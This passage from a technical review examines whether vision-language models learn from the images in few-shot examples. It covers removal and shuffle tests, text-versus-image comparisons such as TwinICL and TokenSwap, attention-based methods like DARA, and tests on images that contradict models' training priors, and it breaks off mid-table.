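Replacing the example images with random ones can also reveal a use of images that the removal test misses. On ImageNet, random images cut OpenFlamingo's score from 18.7% to 6.2%, so it must have registered what the images showed, even though removing them raised the score slightly, to 20.9%. On Rendered SST-2, where the model reads a film review from an image and decides whether it is positive, the removal test wrongly suggests that OpenFlamingo used the content of the example images. It scored about 60% with either the right images or random ones, and 11.2% with none. Guessing between two answers would score about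 50%, so removing the images probably disrupted the form of its answers.

The researchers suggest that IDEFICS responded more to images than OpenFlamingo because its training data, OBELICS, had longer and cleaner documents. This is plausible, but the two also use different language models and image encoders.

How testers choose the examples also matters. When the researchers retrieved examples that resembled the query, replacing the example images with random ones lowered IDEFICS's CIFAR-100 score only from 75.7% to 72.1%, probably because the retrieved labels gave the model most of the information it needed.

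### TrueMICL's contrast

In their later TrueMICL paper, Chen and colleagues ran the removal test on newer models, using both ordinary tasks and new ones that should be unsolvable without the example images. Qwen2-VL scored 78.6% on VQAv2 with no examples, 78.7% with text-only examples and 79.1% with four full examples. On the TrueMICL tasks, it averaged 36.4%, 41.0% and 77.7% under the same conditions.

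The VQAv2 result is very weak evidence about whether Qwen2-VL can use example images. Full examples raised its score by only half a point, so there was almost no gain to divide between text and images. On TrueMICL, images accounted for 89% of the gain. In most TrueMICL tasks, the rule can't be inferred from the text alone. For example, without its picture, each demonstration of the "4 ? 6" puzzle is the same question followed by a number.

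The individual tasks show that the averages depend on the model as well:

| Task | Qwen2-VL: none / text only / full | Idefics3: none / text only / full |
|---|---|---|
| Operator Induction | 13.7 / 18.7 / 67.3 | 6.7 / 10.3 / 16.0 |
| Clock Math | 24.0 / 27.7 / 31.0 | 0.7 / 2.0 / 9.3 |
| Outlier Detection | 41.3 / 46.3 / 86.7 | 50.0 / 52.7 / 59.7 |
| CLEVR Count | 34.3 / 41.7 / 86.0 | 19.0 / 23.0 / 25.0 |
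| Sudoku | 88.0 / 90.0 / 93.3 | 53.3 / 59.3 / 86.7 |
| Palindromic Number | 30.3 / 38.3 / 96.0 | 28.3 / 28.7 / 29.3 |
| Character Classification | 23.0 / 24.3 / 83.3 | 23.7 / 27.3 / 67.7 |
| Average | 36.4 / 41.0 / 77.7 | 26.0 / 29.1 / 42.0 |

Idefics3 gained 12.9 points on average from the example images, but three-quarters of that came from Sudoku and the film characters. On the other five tasks, the images added 4.5 points on average, and less than one on palindromes. Idefics3 could clearly link a new name to a face, but it gained almost nothing from images that demonstrated a pattern or a calculation. Qwen2-VL did well on all of these tasks except the clocks, where the images added only 3.3 points. Qwen2-VL therefore used the images on most of these tasks, while Idefics3 nearly ignored them on several.

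A model may also score low because it misread the images or because it failed to find the rule. To tell which, some researchers compare matched text and image versions of the same task.

On ordinary tasks, the TrueMICL team reported "almost no differences", but the tiny gains they did find came with the images. They tested Qwen2-VL, Idefics3 and Phi-3.5-Vision on three question-answering sets. In all nine cases, scores with text-only examples were within 0.3 points of scores with no examples, while full examples beat text-only ones by 0.4 to 2.2 points. For the Flamingo-type models, by contrast, the text supplied nearly all of the gain. The newer models apparently no longer needed examples to learn the answer format.

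### Shuffled examples and a current model

Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Watch and Learn*, tested Qwen3-VL-8B on five TrueMICL tasks after shuffling which answer went with which image among the examples in a prompt. The prompt still contained every image and answer, so a model that used the images only to identify the general subject would do almost as well.

| Four examples | Accuracy |
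|---|---|
| Correct pairs | 66.6% |
| Images shuffled | 36.1% |
| Answers shuffled | 35.7% |
| Examples that follow a different rule | 16.4% |
| No examples | 32.4% |

Accuracy was barely higher with shuffled examples than with none, so the model's gain depended on correct pairing. With examples of a different rule, accuracy fell well below its level without examples, which suggests that the model followed the wrong rule.

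The model also used hints in the wording of the question. On two of the tasks, accuracy was 78.3% when the question described the calculation, for example by asking for the result of the blue number and the red number. It fell to 44.8% when the prompt only told the model to look at the demonstrations and answer. Shabtay and colleagues conclude that the model relies on textual shortcuts and underuses the images. Across all 11 tasks, the generic instruction lowered accuracy much less, from an average of 69.8% to 62.3%.

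### When the images get in the way

On captioning, dos Santos and colleagues found that most of their seven models did about equally well whether the example images were the originals or black. Two versions of InstructBLIP did better with black images on two of the three benchmarks. The LLaVA models and one InstructBLIP version did better still when the examples contained only captions. The researchers suggest that the images may have distracted the language model.

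Idefics2's base version got much worse when the researchers deleted the images from the examples, especially when there were few examples, but not when they blacked the images out. They attribute the drop to the unfamiliar layout, since the model had learned from alternating images and text. If they had only deleted the images, they might have concluded that the model relied on the images' content.

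These results seem to conflict with those for IDEFICS, whose captions got much worse without the right images. One reason may be that dos Santos and colleagues always retrieved examples with images similar to the query, and a model can adapt the captions of such examples without using their images.

*OMIBench* reports an even less favourable result for images. On its olympiad problems, examples with no images helped most, followed by examples with all their images, then examples with one image each. The paper infers that current models benefit more from textual than from visual context when they reason across images.

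A simpler reason may be that extra images make the problems harder for models. The problems have about three images on average, and accuracy dropped from about 40% to below 15% on those with six or more. Four full examples would add about 12 images from other problems, none of which the model needs to solve the query. The text of an example can still show how to set out a solution. The result therefore supports leaving images out of examples for such problems, but it is weak evidence about tasks whose rule is visible only in the images.

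### What attention measurements can show

Attention weights seem like an easy way to check whether a model uses the images, because researchers can read them directly from an open model. Chen and colleagues, the TrueMICL team, found that 28% of Qwen2-VL's attention went to image tokens and the rest to text. dos Santos and colleagues found that Idefics2 and the LLaVA models focused on the opening text and the end of the prompt, including the query image. After instruction tuning, Idefics2 seemed to ignore the middle of the prompt, where most of the examples are, in all layers but the first.

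Attention weights can show where information could have come from. A model that gives an image no attention in any layer can't be using it. But a high weight doesn't show that the information affected the answer. The 7-billion-parameter InstructBLIP concentrated its attention on the example images and ignored the captions, yet black images didn't lower its scores. dos Santos and colleagues also found no substantial difference between the attention patterns for real and black images, so the weights may reflect where the images are in the prompt more than what they show.

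Percentages are also hard to interpret because an image can take up a thousand tokens and its answer only one, so 28% could be a small amount per image token but a large total.

*Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* traced the attention from each example's answer to its image in a puzzle about spotting the odd shape or colour. In the middle layers, the attention peaked on the correct object, even in prompts where the model answered the query wrongly. To test whether attention matters, the researchers then replaced the attention over image tokens with a uniform distribution. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell from 69.1% with four examples to 45.4%, almost exactly its score without examples, and Gemma-3-12B's fell from 72.9% to 50.6%.

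This is much stronger evidence than a heat map, but it has two weaknesses. Gemma-3-27B dropped to 0.0%, far below its 48.0% without examples, so the change must have broken more than the model's use of the examples. And if the researchers also flattened the attention to the query image, accuracy would have fallen even in a model that ignored its examples.

Their other measurements suggest that the failure happens late in processing. In the middle layers, where the links between answers and objects were clearest, the query's last token barely attended to the examples. It began attending to them only in later layers, where those links had become unreliable. This would mean that a model can attend to the right part of an example image and still fail to apply the rule to the query.

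### Turning up the attention to images

If models pay too little attention to images, one remedy is to increase it. DARA (Dynamic Attention Reallocation), which the TrueMICL team proposed, does this with a few learned numbers. In a self-attention layer, a matrix $S$ contains a score for every pair of tokens. Column $j$ determines how strongly the other tokens draw on token $j$. DARA multiplies the columns that belong to images by learned factors:

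$$S' = S F, \qquad O' = \text{softmax}(S')\,V$$

$F$ is a diagonal matrix of the factors, $V$ holds each token's information, and $O'$ is the layer's new output. The softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The text columns do not change.

DARA gives each image one factor per attention head (one of the parallel units that make up a layer), and only in the model's first layer. With four example images, one query image and 32 heads, there are 5 × 32 = 160 factors. They start at 1 and are trained on a task's 30 support items, while the rest of the model stays fixed.

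In one head of Qwen2-VL, DARA's factor for the second example image was 1.27. This raises an image token's score of 2 to 2.54, which multiplies its weight relative to an unscaled token by $e^{0.54}$, or about 1.7. But it lowers a score of −2 to −2.54, which reduces the relative weight to about 0.6 of what it was. Chen and colleagues describe factors above 1 as amplification, but such factors increase the relative weight only of tokens with positive scores. DARA still raised the overall share of attention on images from 28% to 46.7%.

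The next table shows average accuracy on TrueMICL with four examples. LoRA is a common method that trains small additions to a model's weights. Here it is limited to about as many trainable parameters as DARA.

| Model | Random examples | Retrieved examples | Small LoRA | DARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 77.7% | 79.7% | 80.2% | 83.0% |
| Idefics3 | 42.0% | 43.4% | 45.4% | 48.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 44.6% | 47.1% | 48.7% | 52.8% |

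DARA gained 5 to 8 points over random examples. Nearly half of the gain for Idefics3 and Phi-3.5-Vision came from the film characters, where the small LoRA did almost as well. DARA changed scores on ordinary question answering by at most 0.6 points. A cruder version that forced half of the heads to ignore text completely made the models' output incoherent.

The comparison with LoRA favours DARA because LoRA's size was limited. On Operator Induction, Qwen2-VL reached 72.7% with DARA and 93.3% with a larger LoRA. Adding DARA to that LoRA raised the score by 1.3 points. DARA's advantage is that it trains so few parameters, which matters less to someone who can train more.

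Another objection is that 30 solved items from the same task are training data, so the gain isn't purely in-context learning. But factors trained on one task usually raised accuracy on another, by up to 4.7 points, so at least some of the benefit is general.

Shabtay and colleagues could not reproduce a benefit on a newer model. With the official DARA code for Qwen3-VL, the 8-billion-parameter version averaged 62.3% on their 11 tasks, the same as without DARA. A method from *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* that adjusts attention while the model runs also left the average at 62.3%. Both methods changed only a small fraction of the answers. The two studies used different models, tasks and instructions, so this result doesn't refute the original gains, but it suggests that they depend on the model.

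Training on suitable examples worked much better. Shabtay and colleagues built MIME, a set of 23,578 synthetic episodes in which the rule can be learned only from the examples, and fine-tuned three models on it. Qwen3-VL-8B's average rose from 62.3% to 77.4%. On the five TrueMICL tasks it scored 76.2%, about the same as Claude Opus 5's 76.1%. The trained model also depended more on its examples. Shuffling the images among four examples lowered its score by 52 points, compared with about 31 before training.

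Two further experiments support the idea that models ignore example images because they have had little practice with tasks that require them. Stating the rule in the MIME prompts sharply reduced the gain. The researchers also retrained the older LLaVA-1.5-13B on its original instruction data plus MIME, which raised its TrueMICL score from 18.9% to 39.7%. Adding the same number of ordinary conversations about several images instead raised it only to 21.5%.

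MIME's episodes include arithmetic with numbers in a picture and rules about shapes, which resemble several of the test tasks. Shabtay and colleagues left out the benchmarks whose images overlapped with the training data, but training on similar puzzles can still raise scores. The trained Qwen3-VL-8B scored 58.7% on reading the text inside a red box, a task that looks nothing like MIME, compared with 59.2% before training.

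## Separating seeing the images from working out the task

Suppose a picture shows a pentagon, a heart, a square, a triangle and a circle, in that order. In the demonstrations before it, the answer is always the second shape, though this rule is never stated. The model should answer "heart" but answers "square". It may have misread the picture, confused it with one from the demonstrations, inferred that the answer is the third shape, or found the right rule and miscounted. Accuracy doesn't distinguish these errors, because they all score zero. Removing the demonstration images shows whether a model needs them, but not which step failed.

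Researchers can narrow down why a model fails by running the same episode twice, once with pictures and once with each picture replaced by a list of its shapes, such as "pentagon, heart, square, triangle, circle". The demonstrations, their order, the query and the correct answer stay the same. If a model answers the text version correctly, it can work out the rule and do the counting, so a wrong answer to the picture version involves the images. The modality gap is accuracy with text minus accuracy with images.

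### Thirty-eight rules in words and in shapes

Xue and colleagues built the TwinICL benchmark (September 2026) on this idea. A program draws a sequence from 12 named shapes and computes the answer with one of 38 fixed rules, which fall into four families. It then writes the sequence as words and draws it as a picture, so both versions have the same content, and the answer is text in both. The prompt contains only the demonstrations and the query, with no instruction.

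| Family | Rules | Example | Gap at 16 shots, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 7 | Name the second of five shapes | 17.5 to 49.4 points |
| Relation | 10 | Write "foo" if the first and last shapes match, otherwise "bar" | −0.8 to 4.3 points |
| Aggregation | 2 | Count the distinct shapes | 1.6 to 26.4 points |
| Transformation | 19 | Write the sequence in reverse | 13.2 to 41.4 points |

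The researchers tested six open models, three Qwen3.5 and three Gemma 4, with 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples. Every model did better with text than with images at every number of examples. With 16 examples, the gap ranged from 12 to 29 points and averaged 20. These figures come from about two-thirds of the planned runs. The missing runs with 16 examples are alternative wordings and colour schemes for 17 of the rules, so they are unlikely to change the averages much.

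The gap between text and images widened with more examples. Averaged over the six models, accuracy with text rose from 34% with two examples to 53% with 16, while accuracy with images rose from 20% to 34%. Only Qwen3.5-35B's gap shrank, from 26 points to 12, as its accuracy with images rose from 4.7% with two examples to 37.2% with 16.

### When a small gap means that both versions failed

The Relation family has almost no gap between words and pictures. Six of its ten rules depend on whether two neighbouring shapes in a row of seven match, and on most of these six, every model scored close to 50% in both forms, which is what guessing would give. The small gap is therefore not evidence that models compare shapes equally well in words and in pictures.

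Models score around 80% to 100% on three other Relation rules, which compare the first and last shapes, but a model that always wrote "bar" would usually be right, because two shapes drawn at random from 12 differ 11 times out of 12. With pictures, Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4-E4B all scored 88.7% on sequences of five shapes and 88.0% on sequences of seven. Their scores are unlikely to have matched twice unless all three were giving the same constant answer. Always writing "bar" would average about 62% over the whole family, and the six models averaged between 59% and 65% in both forms, so the family is a poor measure of how well they learned from either.

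In one task, the rule is to swap the last two of seven shapes and leave the others in place. Qwen3.5-27B answered 99.3% of queries correctly when the shapes were given as text and none when they were given as pictures. It could usually read the pictures, since it wrote seven pictured shapes in reverse order correctly 93.2% of the time, which requires recognising every shape and its position. It should therefore also be able to write them with the last two swapped, so it probably failed to work out the rule from the pictures.

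Gemma 4-31B's results on the selection rules support the same conclusion. With pictures, it correctly named the first or last of five shapes almost every time, but the second only 23.4% of the time, compared with 99.6% in text. Random guessing would score 20%.

### Stating the rule

Xue and colleagues then tested whether the gap would disappear if the model no longer had to find the rule. They took five rules with large gaps and gave GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-35B four kinds of prompt, each in a text and an image version. "Unlabelled inputs" are the 16 demonstrations without their answers. The table shows average accuracy with reasoning modes switched off.

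| Prompt | GPT-5.4: text / images / gap | Qwen3.5-35B: text / images / gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rule and query | 100.0 / 81.0 / 19.0 | 97.6 / 45.4 / 52.2 |
| Rule, 16 unlabelled inputs and query | 100.0 / 65.8 / 34.2 | 97.0 / 54.6 / 42.4 |
| Rule, 16 full examples and query | 100.0 / 93.2 / 6.8 | 97.8 / 70.4 / 27.4 |
| 16 full examples and query, no rule | 67.8 / 59.4 / 8.4 | 64.8 / 38.2 / 26.6 |

The first row has only one picture and nothing to infer, yet both models did better with text than with images on all five rules. Part of the gap between text and images in ordinary few-shot tests therefore has nothing to do with learning from examples.

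Some of the gap between the text and image versions may not be about vision either. The text version gives the shapes' names, while the image version leaves the model to choose them. The scoring program accepts "diamond" for "rhombus", but Xue and colleagues mention no other synonyms, so a model that called an oval an ellipse would probably get no credit.

Adding sixteen extra pictures without answers lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 15 points on average, although the model already had the rule and could have ignored them. Qwen3.5-35B improved by about nine points, so extra pictures don't always hurt. Adding the answers helped both models a lot. The researchers can't tell whether the answers confirmed the rule or helped the models connect each picture with its result. The answers also show which names to use, which would help only in the image version.

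Hiding the rule lowered GPT-5.4's score by 32 points with text and 34 with images, and Qwen3.5-35B's by 33 and 32 (last two rows). On average, working out the rule was no harder from images than from text, so something else caused the gap between the two.

However, the average combines very different results for different rules. When Qwen3.5-35B had to infer that the answer was the most frequent of 11 shapes, instead of being told, its accuracy fell from 69% to 17% with images but barely changed with text. When it had to infer that neighbouring duplicates should be merged, its accuracy fell by 38 points with text but did not fall with images.

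GPT-5.4's gap in the last row is small (8.4 points) partly because, without its reasoning mode, it mostly failed to find two of the five rules even in text. On those rules, moving the first two shapes to the end and naming the second shape, it scored 27% or less in both forms.

### An instruction, a reasoning mode and captions

The same two models and five rules served for a test of three aids. A short instruction told the model to learn the task from the demonstrations and reply with only the answer, without revealing the rule. The reasoning mode lets a model write out its working before it answers. Captions listed the correct shape names after each picture. Adding them one after another gave these results with 16 examples:

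| Aids in use | GPT-5.4: text / images | Qwen3.5-35B: text / images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 / 59.4 | 64.8 / 38.2 |
| Instruction | 84.2 / 73.6 | 65.8 / 34.2 |
| Instruction and reasoning | 100.0 / 99.0 | 94.6 / 61.8 |
| Instruction, reasoning and captions | 100.0 / 100.0 | 94.6 / 97.0 |

GPT-5.4 got 99% of the answers right without captions, so it could read the images well enough, and its earlier errors came mostly from how it used the information in them. Qwen3.5-35B reached a comparable score, 97.0%, only with captions. Because the captions contain everything the text version does, that score shows only that the model can infer these rules from text.

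How much each aid seems to help depends on the order in which the aids are added. Reasoning alone raised GPT-5.4's score with images from 59.4% to 98.6%, which left the instruction almost nothing to add. In the table, the instruction comes first, so it seems to add 14 points and reasoning another 25.

For Qwen3.5-35B, reasoning alone raised accuracy with text from 64.8% to 94.4% but lowered accuracy with images from 38.2% to 26.6%, widening the gap to 68 points. Using reasoning and the instruction together raised accuracy with images to 61.8%, although the instruction alone had lowered it.

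It isn't clear why the instruction mattered so much. Xue and colleagues present it as an explanation of what the demonstrations are for, but it also tells the model to give only the answer, and the scoring treats any extra content as an error. GPT-5.4's results with text suggest that the answer-only part may have been important. Turning on reasoning without the instruction cut the model's accuracy at reversing seven words from 100% to 65%, and adding the instruction restored it to 100%. The model could already reverse the words perfectly without reasoning, so it may have lost accuracy by adding a comment to its answer or by reasoning its way to a different idea of what the user wanted.

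Reasoning also changed the comparison between stated and hidden rules. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 scored 96.4% on images when it had both the rule and the examples, and 98.6% with the examples alone, so hiding the rule didn't lower its score. Qwen3.5-35B fell from 82.0% to 26.6%, while its accuracy with text fell only from 100% to 94.4%. So the finding that rules are about equally hard to infer from pictures and words holds for these models only when they don't reason first. Even with reasoning and a stated rule, both models did worse on a single picture than on the equivalent text for all five rules, although GPT-5.4's average gap shrank to 5.8 points.

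Asking older models to reason worked much less well. Zong and colleagues had two 2024-era models first describe how the questions and answers in the examples were related, then answer the query with that description in the prompt. On the "4 ? 6" puzzle with eight examples, this lowered InternLM-XComposer2's accuracy from 28.9% to 5.0% and Qwen-VL-Chat's from 25.0% to 16.7%. However, Qwen-VL-Chat's best score at reading the text inside a red box rose from 24.2% to 30.5%. These models had no reasoning mode like GPT-5.4's, and a wrong description of the rule could mislead them when they answered.

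The evidence on all three aids comes from five rules that Xue and colleagues picked for their large gaps, with one draw of demonstrations and 100 queries per rule. A score on one rule has a standard error of up to five points. The pictures contain only clean shapes, so the near-perfect scores may not carry over to photographs, where several objects overlap and the model has to decide which details matter.

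### Earlier comparisons of text and images

VL-ICL Bench had text versions of some tasks two years earlier. For the counting task, the text lists the objects in the scene with their colours, sizes, shapes and materials. For the arithmetic tasks, text replaces the pictures of the digits. Zong and colleagues made no text version of the task with the red box, since writing out the text in the image would give the answer away. The next table averages the scores of the three models they tested in both forms, InternLM-XComposer2, Qwen-VL-Chat and LLaVA-Next.

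| Task | Text, 1 example | Text, 8 examples | Images, 1 example | Images, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator Induction | 45.0% | 74.4% | 18.7% | 18.0% |
| Interleaved Operator Induction | 42.2% | 71.7% | 9.1% | 5.0% |
| CLEVR Count Induction | 45.8% | 43.7% | 27.0% | 17.7% |

Zong and colleagues conclude that accuracy grows more sharply and consistently with text. That is true of the arithmetic task, but on the counting task nearly all of the gain came with the first example, and the next seven did not help in either form. The models probably understood quickly that they should count but made mistakes in counting.

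They say text does better because it removes the difficulty of seeing the images and makes the prompt much shorter. Prompt length is a serious problem for LLaVA-Next, whose context window can't hold eight pictures and a query. But the other two models still averaged 77.5% on Operator Induction with text and 26.9% with images, so the length limit explains only some of the difference.

Replacing images with text helped less when the model had to generate an image as its answer. When the CoBSAT researchers replaced the example images with descriptions, Emu2-Gen's best score rose from 28.7% to 46.5%, but SEED-LLaMA-14B's fell from 43.8% to 40.5%. Descriptions remove the need to interpret the example images, but they don't make it easier to generate the answer.

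Yu Wang and Sharon Li made a closer comparison in *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, using 2,000 odd-one-out problems. In each problem, one item stands out by its shape and another by its colour, and the examples show which kind of outlier the model should name. The problem comes either as a picture or as a sentence.

| Model | Text: no examples / 4 examples | Images: no examples / 4 examples |
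|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.8% / 88.4% | 45.2% / 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.0% / 80.5% | 43.6% / 76.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49.4% / 91.4% | 44.6% / 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 50.0% / 89.7% | 48.0% / 78.8% |

Without examples, the two forms are about equally hard, but with four examples models score much higher on text. Wang and Li take this as evidence that models have more trouble learning from picture examples than reading pictures. However, half of the queries ask for the colour and half for the shape, so without examples a model that reads perfectly but always names the colour would score 50%. For such a model, reading errors can cost points on only half of the queries, so a small gap without examples grows once the model knows what to name.

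If Gemma-3-12B always named the same feature, its scores of 44.6% with images and 49.4% with text would mean that it lost about a tenth of its correct answers when given pictures. At the same rate, its 91.4% with text would fall to about 82% with images. It actually scored 72.9%, so roughly half of the gap would have some other cause, such as difficulty following several pictures or finding the rule. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the same calculation accounts for the whole gap. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that how much of the gap comes from seeing the images, and how much from learning the task, differs from model to model.

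Wang and Li also sorted the wrong answers. In some, the model named a colour when the examples called for a shape, or the reverse, so it had the wrong rule. In others, it named the right kind of feature but got the value wrong, such as answering "square" for a star. Both kinds of error were more common with pictures. This sorting can't distinguish a model that never found the rule from one that found it but didn't use it, so the researchers turned to the attention measurements that pointed to a failure late in processing.

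If that were the main cause, carrying the rule into the later layers should help. Their method copies the attention pattern from the middle layer that focuses most sharply on the example images into later layers. Across four models and four tasks, it never raised accuracy by more than 1.2 points. Either the copying is a weak remedy or the diagnosis is incomplete. The TwinICL results partly favour the second explanation, because Qwen3.5-35B had trouble with images even when the prompt stated the rule and included no examples.

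None of these comparisons explains how the gap arises in training. *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) studies that question with small transformers trained from scratch and reports a strong asymmetry between the modalities in how in-context learning develops. Larger networks consistently got better at learning from mixed examples, whereas scaling up with a single modality favoured memorising the training data. It is an open question whether the same holds for commercial models, which were trained on far more text than images.

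### The gap in newer models

*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of recent models, replaces some of the words in questions from the text benchmark MMLU with pictures. In a question about a deck of cards, for instance, pictures replace the words "cards" and "aces". The task doesn't involve hidden rules. The benchmark has 1,516 questions with an average of 4.6 pictures each.

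All 42 models did worse with the pictures. The gap averaged 19.6 points and ranged from 4.2, for Gemini 3 Flash, to 47.4. GPT-5.2 fell from 97.2% to 88.7%. Models trained to reason had an average gap of 10.1 points, against 25.5 for the others. Reasoning models are also newer and stronger in other ways, so comparing two versions of one model is fairer. The gap was 18.4 points for the ordinary Qwen3-VL-4B and 10.9 for its reasoning version.

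Hua and colleagues used two controls to find where the loss came from. In the first, they put blank white pictures of the same size in front of the original text questions. The accuracy of nine models changed by no more than one point, so longer input alone did little harm. (GPT-5.4 lost 15 points with unlabelled inputs, but those pictures had content that could distract it.) In the second control, each picture contained the missing word itself. GPT-5.1 scored 98.0% with ordinary text, 97.6% with pictures of words and 90.3% with pictures of things. Seven of the nine models showed the same pattern. For the other two, both weak models, most of the gap came from having to read words in a picture.

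The test probably overstates the gap somewhat. Hua and colleagues asked two people to identify a sample of the pictures by choosing from four words, and the two were right 92.0% and 89.2% of the time. The wrong options were mostly easy to rule out, so the share of unclear pictures may be higher than these error rates. Since each question uses four or five pictures, unclear pictures could account for much of a four-point gap.

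Solved examples didn't reliably narrow the gap. With three examples in the prompt, the three non-reasoning models in this test improved in both forms, but the gap grew in some cases and shrank slightly in others. This shows that examples don't fix a model's problems with seeing images. It has little bearing on how well models learn a new rule from pictures, because the examples were quiz questions about other subjects and the queries were complete without them.

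Other studies give models the whole problem as an image. In *VisTIRA* (2026), GPT-5 solved 79.9% of 5,000 mathematics problems as text and 73.9% as images, while two small Qwen3-VL models lost only one or two percentage points on a random subset of 814 problems. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) found that most models were less accurate when questions were shown as images. In several strong models, accuracy held up fairly well on questions about what a picture shows but fell more on questions that required reasoning or knowledge.

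*Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) offers an explanation for that pattern. Models were far less likely to work through a problem step by step when it arrived as an image, and light fine-tuning raised accuracy with images to at least the level of text. GPT-5.4's results on TwinICL are consistent with this, since turning on reasoning nearly eliminated its errors with images, but reasoning made Qwen3.5-35B worse unless it also had the instruction.

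The most recent closed model in any of these paired tests is the March 2026 version of GPT-5.4, so none of them covers the later GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5 models. GPT-5.4 had only about a point left to gain on five rules with clean shapes, so a useful test of its successors would need paired episodes with harder rules or with pictures as cluttered as the charts in Chartography.

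## Abilities that appear only when examples are given

A model that can interpret a picture and understand a question about it may still answer incorrectly by relying on patterns in its training data. For example, it may say that a three-legged peacock has two legs because nearly every bird in its training data had two. A model that can't count legs might give the same answer. Solved examples can help distinguish these cases, because a model that counts correctly after seeing a few could presumably count already.

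### How strong the habit is

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed five leading models of the time pictures of 91 animals with one leg too many, such as three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. The models had answered every question about unaltered pictures correctly, but they averaged 2.1% accuracy on the altered animals. Of their wrong answers, 94% gave the usual number of legs for the species.

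Newer models do better but remain far behind people. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) paired 554 altered pictures with ordinary versions of the same scene. Across 16 models, average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones. People who saw each picture for a few seconds scored 98.9% on the ordinary pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% on the altered ones. Models gave the usual number of parts much more often when an edit removed a part (64% to 67% of the time) than when it added one (22% to 36%).

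Vo and colleagues also looked for the missing information inside a small model, LLaVA-OneVision, by training a simple classifier on the output of its image encoder. The classifier distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals 95.3% of the time, while the full model was right 49.7% of the time, no better than guessing. The encoder's output therefore seems to contain information about the extra leg that is lost later. But only the images of five-legged animals had an extra editing step, so the classifier may have detected traces of the editing as well as the leg. Even if the encoder does register the leg, the rest of the model may not be able to use that information.

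### Pictures that contradict expectations

For *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (October 2026), researchers at Princeton University tested whether examples bring such abilities out. They call an image prior-conflicting if its correct answer contradicts what a model learned to expect. Their main setting has 650 ordinary and 510 prior-conflicting images in five tasks:

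| Task | Prior-conflicting images | Ordinary | Prior-conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Animals with an unusual number of legs | 90 | 110 |
| Colour | Animals in the wrong colour, such as a pink raven | 120 | 120 |
| Shape | Traffic signs in the wrong shape, such as a diamond-shaped stop sign | 120 | 120 |
| Direction | Objects that face up or down | 160 | 80 |
| Spatial relation | Two objects in an unusual arrangement | 160 | 80 |

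The researchers had Google's Gemini change only the property in question and keep the object, background and lighting the same. Gemini also generated or redrew the ordinary images, so that style wouldn't reveal which images were altered. Two of the researchers then answered the question for each image without knowing the intended answer. They kept an image only if both gave that answer and found the picture clear and realistic.

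The prior-conflicting set had 936 candidates, of which 510 passed. The pass rate was about 90% for colours and shapes but only 36% for leg counts. Image generators also seem to default to what is typical. Vo and colleagues found that Gemini often drew the normal four rings when asked for an Audi with five rings in its logo.

Each prompt contained 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 examples. The researchers balanced the answers, so a 16-shot prompt for the colour task had at least two examples of each of the six colours. Where possible, they used about equal numbers of ordinary and prior-conflicting images. For each task and number of shots, they drew ten sets of examples and averaged the results.

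Two further settings serve as controls and use computer-drawn shapes instead of photographs. In the simple setting, a question might be "How many circles are there?" The model has no habitual answer to such a question, so the score measures whether it can do the basic operation. Without examples, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 93.8% on counting circles and 100% on colours and on shapes, but 33.0% on the animals' legs.

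The no-prior setting also removes the name of the target. The model might have to count "target shapes" and learn only from the examples that these are the circles. Gains in this setting show that a model can work out what a question refers to. They provide little evidence about habit, because the zero-shot question is incomplete.

### What changed with 16 examples

With 16 examples, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL gained 27.2 points on prior-conflicting images and 2.9 on ordinary ones, while the 32-billion version gained 15.1 and lost 1.6. The gains in points by task were:

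| Task | 32B, prior-conflicting | 32B, ordinary | 235B, prior-conflicting | 235B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 32.6 | −7.0 | 29.4 | −6.3 |
| Colour | 15.3 | −3.8 | 18.9 | 2.3 |
| Shape | 12.3 | 0.0 | 15.6 | 0.2 |
| Direction | 21.0 | −0.5 | 39.8 | 3.0 |
| Spatial relation | 5.2 | −0.2 | 12.3 | 2.9 |

Learning the answer format can't easily explain this pattern, because it should help more with ordinary images, where the model has more correct answers that could be marked wrong for their format. Suppose a model is right in substance on 90% of ordinary images and 50% of prior-conflicting ones, and examples raise the share of answers in the accepted format from 80% to 100%. Its score would then rise by 18 points on the ordinary images and 10 on the prior-conflicting ones, but the observed gain was larger on the prior-conflicting images.

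The small gains on ordinary images are partly due to high starting scores, but the 32-billion-parameter model began at 86.9% and could have gained 13 points. Most of the questions showed the answer format in the zero-shot prompt. The traffic sign prompt didn't mention the curly brackets that the scoring program requires for credit, so format learning may have contributed there.

The direction task provides the weakest evidence in the table, despite its large gains. All of its prior-conflicting images, but none of its ordinary ones, show objects facing up or down. A model might therefore have trouble with these two directions whatever the object.

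Smaller models gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on images that conflicted with prior knowledge. They also seem to have made little use of the examples' content. When the answers were shuffled among 32 examples in the simple setting, the largest model's accuracy fell from 81.1% to 57.5%, while the 2-billion-parameter model's fell only from 63.7% to 63.4%.

The researchers also compared five model families at around 30 billion parameters and reported overall gains of 9.7 to 30.3 points. The last column below shows each gain recalculated from the paper's scores for the five tasks, weighted by the number of images.

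| Model | No examples | 16 examples | Reported gain | Gain from task scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 69.9% | 79.6% | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 75.2% | 86.6% | 11.5 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 49.1% | 64.7% | 15.5 | 2.3 |
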